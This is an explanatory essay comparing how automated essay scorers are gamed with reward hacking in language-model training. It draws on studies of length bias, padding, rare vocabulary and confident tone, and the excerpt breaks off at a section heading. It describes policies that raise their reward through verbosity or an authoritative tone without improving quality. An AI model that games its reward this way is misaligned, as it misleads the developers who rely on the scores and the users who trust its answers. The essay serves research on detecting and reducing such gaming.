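# Essay Scorer Gaming and Reward Model Hacking

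## How essay scorers, reward models and AI judges are built

Essay-scoring software predicts the mark that a human rater would give a student's essay. Testing organizations adopted it largely to save the cost of human marking, and several American states use it to score essays in their standardized tests. Developers of large language models similarly train one model to score another model's answers, then adjust the second model until its answers score highly. In both cases the score approximates a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as good writing or helpfulness, and scores have sometimes risen without any improvement in that quality.

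An assessment official in Utah, where software alone marked the tests, described students who had found that padding could earn good marks. Some wrote one good paragraph and copied it four times to make a five-paragraph essay, which scored well. Others added long quotations from the text they were supposed to analyze, and one student got a good mark for a page filled with the letter b. Smith (2018) reported on the practice for the American broadcaster NPR in *More States Opting To 'Robo-Grade' Student Essays By Computer*, and Ravitch (2018) quoted the official's examples on her blog in *robo grading student essays is garbage*. These examples are anecdotes, so they show that padding can work, but not how often.

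*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls it a recurring finding that learned scores rise with the length of an answer and that language models trained on them become verbose too. The way people build graders helps explain how length comes to affect the score.

### From marked essays to a predicted mark

The first essay scorer was Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and first reported on in 1966. Page coined two terms that specialists still use. A *trin* is a variable of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as the aptness of a writer's word choice. A *prox* is something a computer can measure that approximates or correlates with a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Computers of the 1960s could not measure trins, so Page looked for proxes. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer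 Grading of Essays* describes this search and is still one of the plainest accounts of how an essay scorer is built.

He took 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, each of which at least four teachers had judged independently for overall quality. His team then guessed at measurable variables that might go along with those judgments and wrote FORTRAN routines to count them. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and an IBM 7040 computer turned each essay into thirty numbers: words, commas, paragraphs, prepositions, spelling errors, average word length and so on. The last step was multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the weights for which a weighted sum of the thirty numbers comes closest to the teachers' marks:

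predicted mark = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₃₀f₃₀

Each f is one of the counts (after some simple transformations) and each w is its fitted weight. To mark a new essay, the program computes each f for that essay, multiplies it by its fitted weight, and adds up the results.

The individual proxes that correlated best with the teachers' marks were the variation in word length (.53) and the average word length (.51), where 1 is a perfect match. The number of words in the essay correlated at only .32, but it had the largest weight in the fitted formula, slightly ahead of the variation in word length. All thirty proxes together correlated at .71 with the marks, accounting for about half of the variation. Page then fitted the weights on 138 essays, used them to mark 138 others, and printed the correlations among four human judges and the computer under the heading "Which one is the Computer?" The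 correlations ranged from .44 to .61, and the computer could not be identified from them.

Critics told Page that a computer might be able to judge spelling but would fail at originality. So in 1966 he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same thirty counts predicted the ratings for creativity (.71) about as well as those for mechanics (.69). Page took this as an answer to the critics, but it can equally be read as a warning, since none of the thirty counts measures originality. Presumably the students whom the teachers found creative also tended to use longer and more varied words, which would be enough for a regression to predict their ratings. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order, which is crucial to a human reader. Most of the thirty counts would stay the same if someone shuffled the words within every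 sentence.

For decades, Page continued to defend scoring essays by proxes, measurable features that stand in for writing quality, and he told Education Week (1995) that they "do a good job." The article described a later version of his program, tuned on 1,014 essays from a set of 1,314 that human judges had already rated. It gave essay length as an example of a prox, because raters tend to give longer essays higher marks.

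The best-documented successor is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization behind the GRE and TOEFL, has used since 1999. Its developers used regression to select from more than sixty features in the first version. They usually ran a new regression for each essay question, so a feature could raise the score on one question and lower it on another. Ben-Simon and Bennett objected in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* that such weights are optimal for predicting the scores of one particular group of readers and have little to do with any developed theory of good writing.

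ETS responded with a smaller and more legible set. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe ten features in four groups:

- Four features are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The program finds many grammatical errors by looking for neighboring words that occur together much more rarely in edited text than one would expect.
- Two features concern structure. "Organization" compares the essay with a five-paragraph model (an introduction, three main points with support, a conclusion), and "development" is the average length of those elements.
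- Two features concern words in general: how rare they are in English, and how many letters they have.
- Two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of already marked essays on the same question, at each score from 1 to 6.

The program standardizes each of its ten features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts them all on one scale. It then takes a weighted average of the results and rescales it so that the machine's scores have the same mean and spread as a human rater's. People can set the weights by judgment or by regression. Attali and Burstein found that a single fixed set of weights did about as well as the statistically optimal ones on more than 25,000 essays.

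Organization and development generally received the highest weights. The two features that depend on the topic made up about 15 percent of the total weight on average, and neither measures whether a claim is true or whether one sentence follows from another. The designers took care to make the features relatively independent of length, but the error rates still depend on it. For statistical reasons, the program adds one to the number of errors before dividing by the number of words, so if two essays have no errors, the longer one has the lower error rate.

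ETS acknowledges in *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?* that the program "doesn't have the ability to read." ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* lists much the same feature groups today, plus credit for idiomatic phrasing, and describes evaluating an argument's structure as a goal of continuing research. The engine also flags off-topic or inconsistent responses for review. In the GRE and TOEFL, ETS combines the engine's score with human ratings.

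Most recent research has moved away from hand-picked features. Li and Ng (2024), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, trace the change to the early 2010s, when large sets of marked essays became public. The most important was the ASAP collection from a 2012 competition, which had up to 1,800 essays on a single question. Researchers first fed longer and longer lists of features to standard learning algorithms. From about 2016 they trained neural networks that learn their own representation of the text, and later they adapted pretrained language models such as BERT to the task. Like Page's system, these models learn from human marks to predict a mark, but they don't need a list of proxes. Li and Ng note that the output of many neural scorers is hard to interpret, although some researchers have begun to apply methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the score. They also report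 that a scorer trained on essays about one question often does considerably worse on another, a sign that the relation it learned between text and mark is specific to the kind of writing it was trained on.

### From chosen answers to a reward

A reward model, like an essay scorer, takes a text and returns a number, but developers train it on comparisons rather than marks. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a neural network to score the chosen answers higher than the rejected ones. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as the standard first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

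The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the annotator will choose a:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

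loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.31 if the answer the annotator chose scores one point higher than the other answer, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training corrects the two scores more strongly in the second case.

This loss measures how well the reward model predicts annotators' choices, not how helpful an answer is. Suppose annotators chose the longer answer in 60 percent of pairs, perhaps because longer answers often contained more useful detail. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would minimize its loss by giving the longer one a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. A real reward model has the whole text as input, but a length bonus will still lower its loss wherever length helps predict the choice after everything else the network has picked up. This is similar to Page's regression, except that the network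 learns its own features and nobody can simply read off the weight it gives each one.

More data of the same kind will not necessarily remove the bonus. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions can explain the same set of choices, however large, and that a feature which merely accompanies quality may be impossible to distinguish from one that contributes to it. Even in the best case, the comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so adding five points to the reward for every answer to one question leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. A reward of 5 can therefore be interpreted only by comparison with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt, whereas an e-rater score of 5 is a place on a six-point scale that human raters also use.

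The trained reward model then goes to work on the language model itself, which in this role is called the policy. Developers adjust the policy to make the following as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is a prompt and y is the policy's answer to it. The first part is the average score of the policy's answers. On its own, it would push training toward whatever text the reward model scores highest, however strange. The second part is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. The KL divergence in this penalty measures how much more probable the trained policy's answers are under the policy than under the starting model, averaged on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy produces answers that the starting model would rarely have given.

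The policy that strikes the best balance has an exact formula, which Lamparth and colleagues also use. Under that policy, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β). If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. A small β therefore means strong optimization pressure, and doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

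The KL penalty does not measure quality. It penalizes a real improvement as much as an equally large shift toward padding, so if the one-point lead in the example came from padding, the padded answer becomes 22,000 times as likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), adjust the policy directly from the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. This does not seem to avoid the problem, since the verbosity that Lamparth and colleagues describe also occurs with DPO.

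For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned score with an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of software tests. Wang and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of these checks. Automatic checks are of little use for judging whether an explanation is clear or an essay well argued, so developers still depend on reward models and AI judges for that kind of text.

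### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model instructed, often with a written rubric, to grade an answer or choose the better of two. It may need no marked examples because it has instructions instead. During training, it can choose between answers in place of a human annotator, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or it can score the policy's answers directly. Wang and colleagues observe that this trains the policy toward one model's approximation of human values, and that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

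Li and Ng report that since 2023 researchers have also asked large language models to mark student essays, using either the rubric alone or the rubric and a handful of marked examples. Under the rubric for one of the ASAP questions, only essays with "fully elaborated reasons with specific details," strong organization and a heightened awareness of audience get the top mark. A language model that marks essays by this rubric is both an essay scorer and an AI judge, so a student writing for it faces the same kind of grader as a policy in training.

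A rubric names the trins in the instructions, but that doesn't settle Page's difficulty, because the marks may still follow a prox that accompanies them. Only an experiment can show which the marks follow, as with any other grader.

### Validity, agreement and Goodhart's law

Testing specialists' terms for these problems apply to both essay scorers and reward models. The *construct* is the quality that the makers of a test or reward want to measure. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman defines construct validity as an instrument's ability to measure something that cannot be measured directly, such as intelligence or writing ability. He argues that e-rater lacks it because essay scorers "do not react to language; they merely count it." A *proxy* is the measurable quantity that takes the construct's place, such as one of Page's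 proxes or a reward. A *surface feature* is a property of a text, such as its length or its share of rare words, that a writer can change without changing the text's quality.

The psychologist Samuel Messick used the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences in scores that come from something other than what the test is meant to measure. If two students write equally well and one gets a higher mark because she pasted in long quotations, the difference is construct-irrelevant. Length is harder to classify because some of the extra words in a long essay may add substance, in which case part of the higher mark is deserved.

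Developers of essay scorers have mostly defended them with statistics showing how closely they agree with human raters. The standard statistic is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a mark two points off counts four times as much as a mark one point off. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. Essay scorers do well on this kind of evidence. ETS cites a 2010 study in which e-rater agreed with a human rater on certain TOEFL and GRE tasks more closely than two human raters agreed with each other. The usual measure for a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of new pairs of answers in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose.

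But agreement with human raters is weak evidence of validity. Attali and Burstein, who helped build e-rater, wrote that a program that considered only an essay's length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another, and "clearly, such a system is not valid." They preferred to check scores against other measures of the same ability. In their data, nearly 2,000 students had each submitted two essays on different questions, and e-rater's scores were more consistent across the two essays than a single human rater's. This is a better test, though not a decisive one, because a program that counted words would also give consistent scores to a student who habitually writes long essays.

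The gap between agreement and validity is even wider for reward models. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, because training depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Even perfect ranking accuracy would therefore not determine what the policy learns to write.

Agreement between computer and human scores also depends on whose essays are compared. In 1995, Page and his colleague Nancy Petersen listed the objection that computer scoring may succeed only with essays written in good faith, and that a playful or hostile student could defeat it. High agreement on ordinary essays does not answer this objection. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is popularly worded as follows: "When a measure becomes a target,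 it ceases to be a good measure." *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) restates it in terms of validity. A score may be valid for the systems on which researchers first check it, but once developers build systems to raise that score, the population of systems has changed and the original check no longer covers it. Fitted weights have the same limit, and Page fitted his to essays by students who had never heard of his thirty counts.

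*Gaming* is raising a score without a matching gain in the construct, whoever or whatever does it. *Reward hacking* is gaming by a policy, where the reward rises but the quality it stands for does not. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a narrower formal definition, which requires true quality to fall and so would exclude padding that wastes the reader's time without making the answer worse. The broader sense is more useful for a comparison with essays, because a padded essay may be no worse than the shorter version and still get a mark it has not earned.

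### What a precedent would have to show

Thomas and Uminsky (2020) already connected essay scorer gaming and reward hacking through Goodhart's law in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. They count essay-grading software that rewards "sophisticated garbage" among the harms of overemphasizing metrics, along with video recommendations that promote extremism and good teachers losing their jobs over an algorithm's rating. They argue that the law should apply especially strongly to deep learning, because training a model by definition makes a measure the target.

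However, they do not compare the mechanisms. They say reward hacking usually refers to the internal behavior of an algorithm, whereas they are interested in systems that mix human and algorithmic behavior. Goodhart's law is also broad. Another of their examples is the English health service, where hospitals under pressure to shorten emergency department waits kept patients queuing in ambulances and turned stretchers into "beds" by putting them in hallways. That is gaming too, but it is little help in deciding how to train a reward model. For essay scoring to be a precedent in any stronger sense, two further things must be true.

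Essay scorer gaming and reward model hacking may have the same cause. The way the graders are built appears to support this, since both take their weights from human judgments and give credit to whatever accompanied quality in the judged examples. But human raters may themselves give higher marks to long sentences and impressive words, in which case the grader has accurately reproduced their preferences. Wyoming Public Media (2012) described essay scorers this way, as programs that adopt whatever their human graders seemed to like. If a grader rewards features that merely accompanied quality, it needs better features or more varied examples, but if it has reproduced a failing of the raters, their judgments have to change first. Separating the two explanations requires experiments that change a surface feature, hold quality fixed, and compare the grader's response with that of careful human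 readers.

The other is that remedies from educational testing still work when a policy is being trained. ETS can pair e-rater with a human rater because each candidate hands in a few essays, once. A policy in training produces far more answers, and its next answers depend on the scores of the last ones. A remedy carries over only if it keeps the score tied to the construct under those conditions. Developers can find out by checking the trained policy's answers against a *held-out measure*, a second measure of the same construct that nobody is optimizing.

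## Why longer answers score higher

Human raters usually give longer essays higher marks, and scores from programs trained on those marks tend to correlate with length even more strongly. Reward models also tend to score longer answers higher, sometimes even after developers balance the training data to prevent it. It is harder to determine how much of the extra credit is undeserved.

### Length in human marks

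*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found correlations of .50 to .70 between the length of a written answer and its mark. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in marks that length can account for, here 25 to 49 percent. The paper gives a figure of 39 percent for the essay in the SAT, the American college admissions test. Critics of the SAT essay often said that length was the best predictor of the score, according to *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* (Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, 2007), a study by researchers at the College Board, which runs the test.

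The relation was even stronger in the TOEFL essays that Chodorow and Burstein (2004) analyzed in *Beyond Essay Length*. Word count and its square together explained 53 percent of the variance in the human ratings. Including the square means that extra words can count for less in an essay that is already long. Page needed thirty counts to explain about half of the variance in his teachers' marks, although his essays and raters were different.

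A useful essay scorer therefore has to predict marks better than word count alone does. The early version e-rater99 explained little of the variance in human scores beyond what length predicted. The later e-rater01 did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. Chodorow and Burstein also checked whether length explained the differences in scores among native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. It did not fully explain them, since human readers and e-rater01 still produced the same pattern of differences after controlling for length. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite the same study as evidence that human raters respond to characteristics of writing that the program misses. This is a reason for caution about claims that programs score as accurately as people, such as the claim in the 2012 vendor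 comparison that Perelman (2024) disputes in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*.

How closely scores follow length also depends on the test. Perelman compared several sets of data, including College Board reports and assessments he had given at MIT. Length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes to write, about 20 percent when they had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. In one study of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, the figure was 1.7 percent. He concludes that the strong relation is an artifact of making students write quickly about something they may have hardly thought about. This is plausible, but the students and questions also differed between tests. A word limit also makes essays more similar in length, which lowers the correlation even if raters favor long essays.

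### How essay scorers strengthen the pattern

Ben-Simon and Bennett studied essays by American eighth-graders who had each answered two questions for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national testing program. They compared a human rater's marks with the scores from four versions of e-rater. One was the first version, with features selected by regression. The other three used the same fixed set of twelve features, including word count, and differed only in how they weighted them.

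| Source of the score | Weight on word count | Correlation with length, essay 1 | Correlation with length, essay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | – | .57 | .66 |
| e-rater, features selected by regression | – | .74 | .81 |
| e-rater, weights from regression, except length | 30% | .81 | .84 |
| e-rater, weights from expert committee 1 | 19% | .87 | .87 |
| e-rater, weights from expert committee 2 | 2% | .73 | .76 |

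The 30 percent was a common default at the time, not a measure of how much the human raters valued length. Ben-Simon and Bennett note that developers often set this weight by judgment to keep length from counting too much. Each committee of five writing experts chose all twelve weights itself. Only committee 1 saw the regression's weights before making its final choice, which may be why the two committees' weights for length were so far apart.

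All four versions followed length more closely than the human rater did. Committee 1 gave word count a weight of 19 percent instead of 30, yet the resulting scores followed length more closely than before, apparently because the committee gave more weight to organization and development. Development is the average length of an essay's parts, and this version of e-rater measured organization by the number of parts, so multiplying the two gives roughly the total word count. According to Perelman, two ETS researchers later found that they could substitute word count for both features. Removing length from a scorer may therefore change little if the remaining features still reflect it.

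The closer relation with length did not make the e-rater scores a better measure of writing ability. For 687 of the students, Ben-Simon and Bennett also had results from the main NAEP writing test, which used different questions and different raters. The human marks correlated with those results at .52 for the first essay and .56 for the second, while the e-rater scores correlated at .44 to .49 for the first and .47 to .53 for the second.

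### A worked example

A small example shows how a regression comes to reward padding. Suppose that length and some measure of content each correlate .7 with quality, and that they are related to each other only through quality. Their correlation with each other is then .7 × .7 = .49. Put all three in standard units, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The regression that best predicts quality from the other two has to satisfy two equations:

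w(length) + 0.49 · w(content) = 0.7

0.49 · w(length) + w(content) = 0.7

The left side of the first equation is how strongly the predicted score varies with length, and the right side is how strongly quality varies with length. The second equation has the same form, with content in place of length. Since the equations are symmetrical, the two weights are equal, and each is 0.7/1.49, or about 0.47.

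If a student pads an essay by two standard deviations of length without changing its content or quality, the predicted score rises by 2 × 0.47 = 0.94, almost a full standard deviation of quality. Predicted scores vary less than quality does (their standard deviation is about 0.81), so if they follow a normal distribution, an average essay padded this way would outscore about 88 percent of unpadded essays.

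Content alone would explain 49 percent of the variation in quality, and adding length raises this to 66 percent. A developer who checks the formula's agreement with raters on ordinary essays therefore has good reason to keep length in it. The weight of 0.47 is correct as long as students write as they did before.

The example also helps explain the NAEP results. Quality correlates .7 with length, but the predicted score correlates .86 with it, because the score consists only of length and content, whereas quality also depends on things that neither of them measures. In any regression that includes length, the following holds:

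correlation of score with length = (correlation of mark with length) / (correlation of mark with score)

In the example this is .7/.81. Poorer prediction makes the divisor smaller, so the scores follow length more closely. The rule is only approximate for the version of e-rater that presets the weight at 30 percent. For the first NAEP essay it gives .57/.67 = .85, but the actual figure was .81. For the second it gives .66/.72 = .92, but the actual figure was .84. So an essay scorer can depend on length more than its human raters do, even if nobody has chosen a bad weight.

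### Length in reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length in RLHF with language models of 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained reward models on three collections of paired answers, then trained a policy against each reward model. In WebGPT, human annotators chose between long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the better answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model generated both replies, one meant to be better and one meant to be worse. Lengths in the table are in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

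| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | .72 | .55 | .67 |
| Average answer length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Each correlation is calculated among eight answers to the same prompt, so it does not merely reflect the fact that some questions need longer answers. The last row compares rewards before and after training within groups of answers of similar length. On WebGPT, the gain almost disappeared within these groups, so the policy had raised its reward almost entirely by writing more. The Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, which limited how much the policy could gain by adding words.

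The annotators' preference for length looks too weak to explain this. On WebGPT they chose the longer answer in only 55.7 percent of pairs, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores followed length most closely. The worked example suggests that when a reward model has learned little, the few things it has learned make up most of the score, and the WebGPT model predicted only 61.5 percent of choices correctly. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this during training. On most pairs, the reward models gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, whether or not the annotators had preferred it.

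They also balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every length difference. On WebGPT this removed the correlation with length, but accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing, so the reward model had apparently relied mostly on length. On RLCD the correlation only fell from .67 to .62, so imbalanced pairs cannot have been the main cause there. The most encouraging result was on Stack, where a policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, and AI judges preferred them to the standard policy's much longer answers in 57 percent of comparisons.

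In their most striking experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

This reward does not depend on what the answer says and is highest when the answer has exactly the target length (between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the data). AI judges still preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's in 56 percent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. For policies trained with the learned reward models, the figures were 58, 58 and 63 percent.

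Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have favored longer answers, but a second comparison suggests that length alone doesn't explain why the policy trained on length won. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons. Answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from reaching the target length with repetitive text, so it wrote more descriptive answers instead. If so, training for length can sometimes improve an answer.

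Length bias also appears in newer and larger models. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write creatively, mostly in Chinese. In one run, a reward model gave each answer a single number, as in ordinary RLHF. The resulting answers averaged 1,872 in length, of which 417 was redundant explanation, such as praise for how well the answer met the request. In another run, the grader was a language model that wrote a critique of two answers before scoring them. Those answers averaged 1,292, including 58 of explanation, so the explanations account for more than half of the difference between the runs.

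A separate model that Jia and colleagues had fine-tuned on examples, without reinforcement learning, averaged 1,251. The first run did not start from that length, so the gap between 1,251 and 1,872 does not measure how much training lengthened its answers. The two runs also used different training algorithms, which may explain part of the difference between them. But the extra length did not make the first run's answers better. Another reward model, which Jia and colleagues used only for evaluation and which agreed well with human judgments, gave them an average of 2.83, against 3.84 for the other run's shorter answers. Some of the first run's answers had degenerated into gibberish. Yet its reward model had predicted people's choices between pieces of creative writing more accurately than the other run's grader, getting 64.7 percent right against 57.5 percent.

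### Bias or a fair sign of developed ideas

In educational testing, defenders of length point out that a writer needs a certain number of words to develop an argument. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite findings that longer essays tend to contain more devices that connect sentences. In a study of primary school writing, length correlated .62 with ratings of content but only .09 with correct spelling and grammar, so the longer texts seem to have had more substance. In a foreign language, the ability to write at length within a time limit may itself be part of what the test should measure. Critics reply that length earns this credit mainly in hurried tests. Perelman observes that brevity is an advantage in most other kinds of writing, such as the one- or two-page business memo.

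Singhal and colleagues make a similar concession about reward models. They write that a longer answer may be more informative, but they worry that training improved little else. The argument from fluency does not apply here, however. A student who writes 400 words of English in half an hour has shown some command of the language, but a language model can produce 400 words on almost any subject, so the word count is not evidence of its ability. A defense of length in reward models has to rest on what the additional words contain.

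The correlations cannot settle this dispute. In the worked example, better writers wrote longer essays, but length contributed nothing to quality. If instead length and content each raised quality by 0.47 standard deviations for every standard deviation of their own, and correlated .49 with each other, each would correlate with quality at 0.47 + 0.49 × 0.47 = .70, as before. The regression gives the same weights in both cases, but adding two standard deviations of length leaves quality unchanged in the first and raises it by 0.94 standard deviations in the second.

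A common remedy is to control for ability statistically, as Fleckenstein and colleagues did in their first study. They used 2,389 essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to discuss whether a teacher's ability to relate well to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Trained ETS raters scored the essays from 0 to 5. The researchers combined each student's English grade, reading and listening scores, and self-assessment as a writer into one measure of proficiency, which correlated only .36 with essay length.

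Proficiency and background variables such as gender and general cognitive ability explained 38 percent of the variance in the marks. Adding length raised this to 62 percent. Among students with the same measured proficiency, 82 extra words (one standard deviation) went with a mark about 0.3 points higher. This fits the view that raters overvalue length but doesn't prove it. The measure of proficiency did not include skill at constructing an argument, for example, and students who argue well may also write more. Fleckenstein and colleagues say that such unmeasured abilities could account for some of the 24 percentage points that length added.

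Their second study therefore used essays in which length and quality were unrelated. They chose 45 essays from the first study, five for each combination of mark (2, 3 or 4) and length (short, medium or long). Using the same scoring guide as the ETS raters, 84 trainee teachers each rated nine essays, one from each combination. If the trainees had overvalued length, the long essays should have received higher ratings, but the short ones averaged 3.11, against 2.78 for medium essays and 2.70 for long ones. The difference was largest among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

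The trainees preferred the shorter of two essays with the same ETS mark, but they may not have been biased against length. The study used the ETS raters' marks as its measure of quality. If those raters gave credit for length, a long essay with a 3 owed part of its mark to its length and was otherwise weaker than a short essay with a 3. Unbiased trainees would then also have preferred the short essay.

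Fleckenstein and colleagues consider this possibility but find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained experts, and they regard the experts' credit for length as at least partly justified. Their own evidence weakens this argument. They cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did, and they say that the ETS raters' training included "a keen appreciation of text length." Such training could teach a bias as easily as remove one. Nobody in this study lengthened or shortened any essays, so the long and short essays may also have differed in other ways.

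### What an experiment adds

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how length affects scores from process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. They lengthened steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them more verbosely. The same reward model consistently gave the longer versions higher scores than the originals.

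A wordier step is no more correct than the original, so this extra credit is a bias. Rewording a step can change its style as well as its length, so the duplicated steps are a cleaner test of the effect of length. Zheng and colleagues present the main result as a plot of score against length for the reworded steps, which shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

Researchers can also use mathematics to test whether a preference for length helps a reward model choose correct answers. Zheng and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 16 solutions to each problem and let the reward model choose one. On a set of 500 competition-style problems, the reward model chose a correct solution 44.8 percent of the time, and its choices averaged 556 tokens. After they corrected its scores for length, without retraining it, accuracy rose to 48.0 percent and the average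 fell to 370 tokens. If length had been a useful sign of correct reasoning, removing its influence should have made the choices worse. They warn, though, that a very short step may leave out necessary reasoning, so the shortest solution is not always the best.

Essays and open-ended answers have no answer key, so a similar experiment would need careful human readers to confirm that padding had not changed the quality. It would also need a third version of each text that adds as many words as the padded version but uses them for a new reason or a better example. If a grader raised its score equally for both longer versions, it would be giving credit for length alone.

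## Vocabulary, style and nonsense text that scores well

Surface features other than length can also raise a score. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to write essays that e-rater would mark higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers who marked the same essays came within one point of each other 92 percent of the time, but e-rater came within one point of the readers only 65 percent of the time, according to a position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2013). The writers were trying to cause disagreement, so the 65 percent is not e-rater's usual rate of agreement.

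The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list some of the strategies that worked: repeating whole paragraphs, varying the sentence structure, using sophisticated vocabulary, and adding words such as "however" that signal how ideas connect. E-rater now flags repetitive essays. Some essays that scored too low had subtle transitions between ideas, so e-rater seems to have missed connections that the writer did not spell out.

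Reward models overvalue comparable features in a model's answers, such as lists, bold type, a confident tone and agreement with the user. These features, like the ones in essays, were probably useful signs of quality in the texts that people had judged.

### Rare words and a confident tone

Page counted uncommon words because he expected students with better diction to use more of them. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) compares this to judging how well read people are by the bookshelves in their house. The inference is usually sound, but it can fail if an interior decorator bought the books by the foot. Students can likewise raise e-rater's measures of word rarity and word length by memorizing a list of long, rare words.

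It is less clear how much they would gain. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) randomly selected up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays and had a program replace them with longer, rarer synonyms. Cahill and colleagues report that 80 to 90 percent of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that 5 percent of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

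His objection has some merit, because the scores were probably rounded to whole numbers. On a finer scale, almost every essay's score would have changed a little. Suppose the unrounded scores are spread evenly between whole numbers. If the rarer words add 0.1 to every unrounded score, 10 percent of the essays will gain a full point and the rest will keep the same score. So if all the changes were increases, the replacements added about 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. That is a reasonable gain for replacing ten words, although replacing fifty might not add five times as much.

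The trick may also fail with other scorers. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) studied two neural networks trained on the ASAP essays, using a method that divides an essay's predicted mark among its words. Rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" counted against the writer. One possible reason for the difference from e-rater is that its developers built word rarity into its formula, whereas the networks learned only from high school essays, in which such words hardly ever occur.

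A confident tone helps a model's answers score well, much as sophisticated vocabulary helps an essay. Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the easily learned features that consistently won human approval. Annotators probably had some reason to like it, because people who know a subject tend to state things plainly, while people who are guessing tend to hedge. Confident answers may well have been right more often, and an annotator who cannot check the facts may have little else to judge by. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, cite earlier work in which reward models favored answers that looked correct to people over answers that were correct.

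An unjustifiably confident tone can do more harm than unnecessary rare words. Readers can usually tell when an essay is full of needlessly long words. But people often ask a language model a question because they don't know the answer, so they may believe a false one if it sounds certain.

### Connectives, stock phrases and lists

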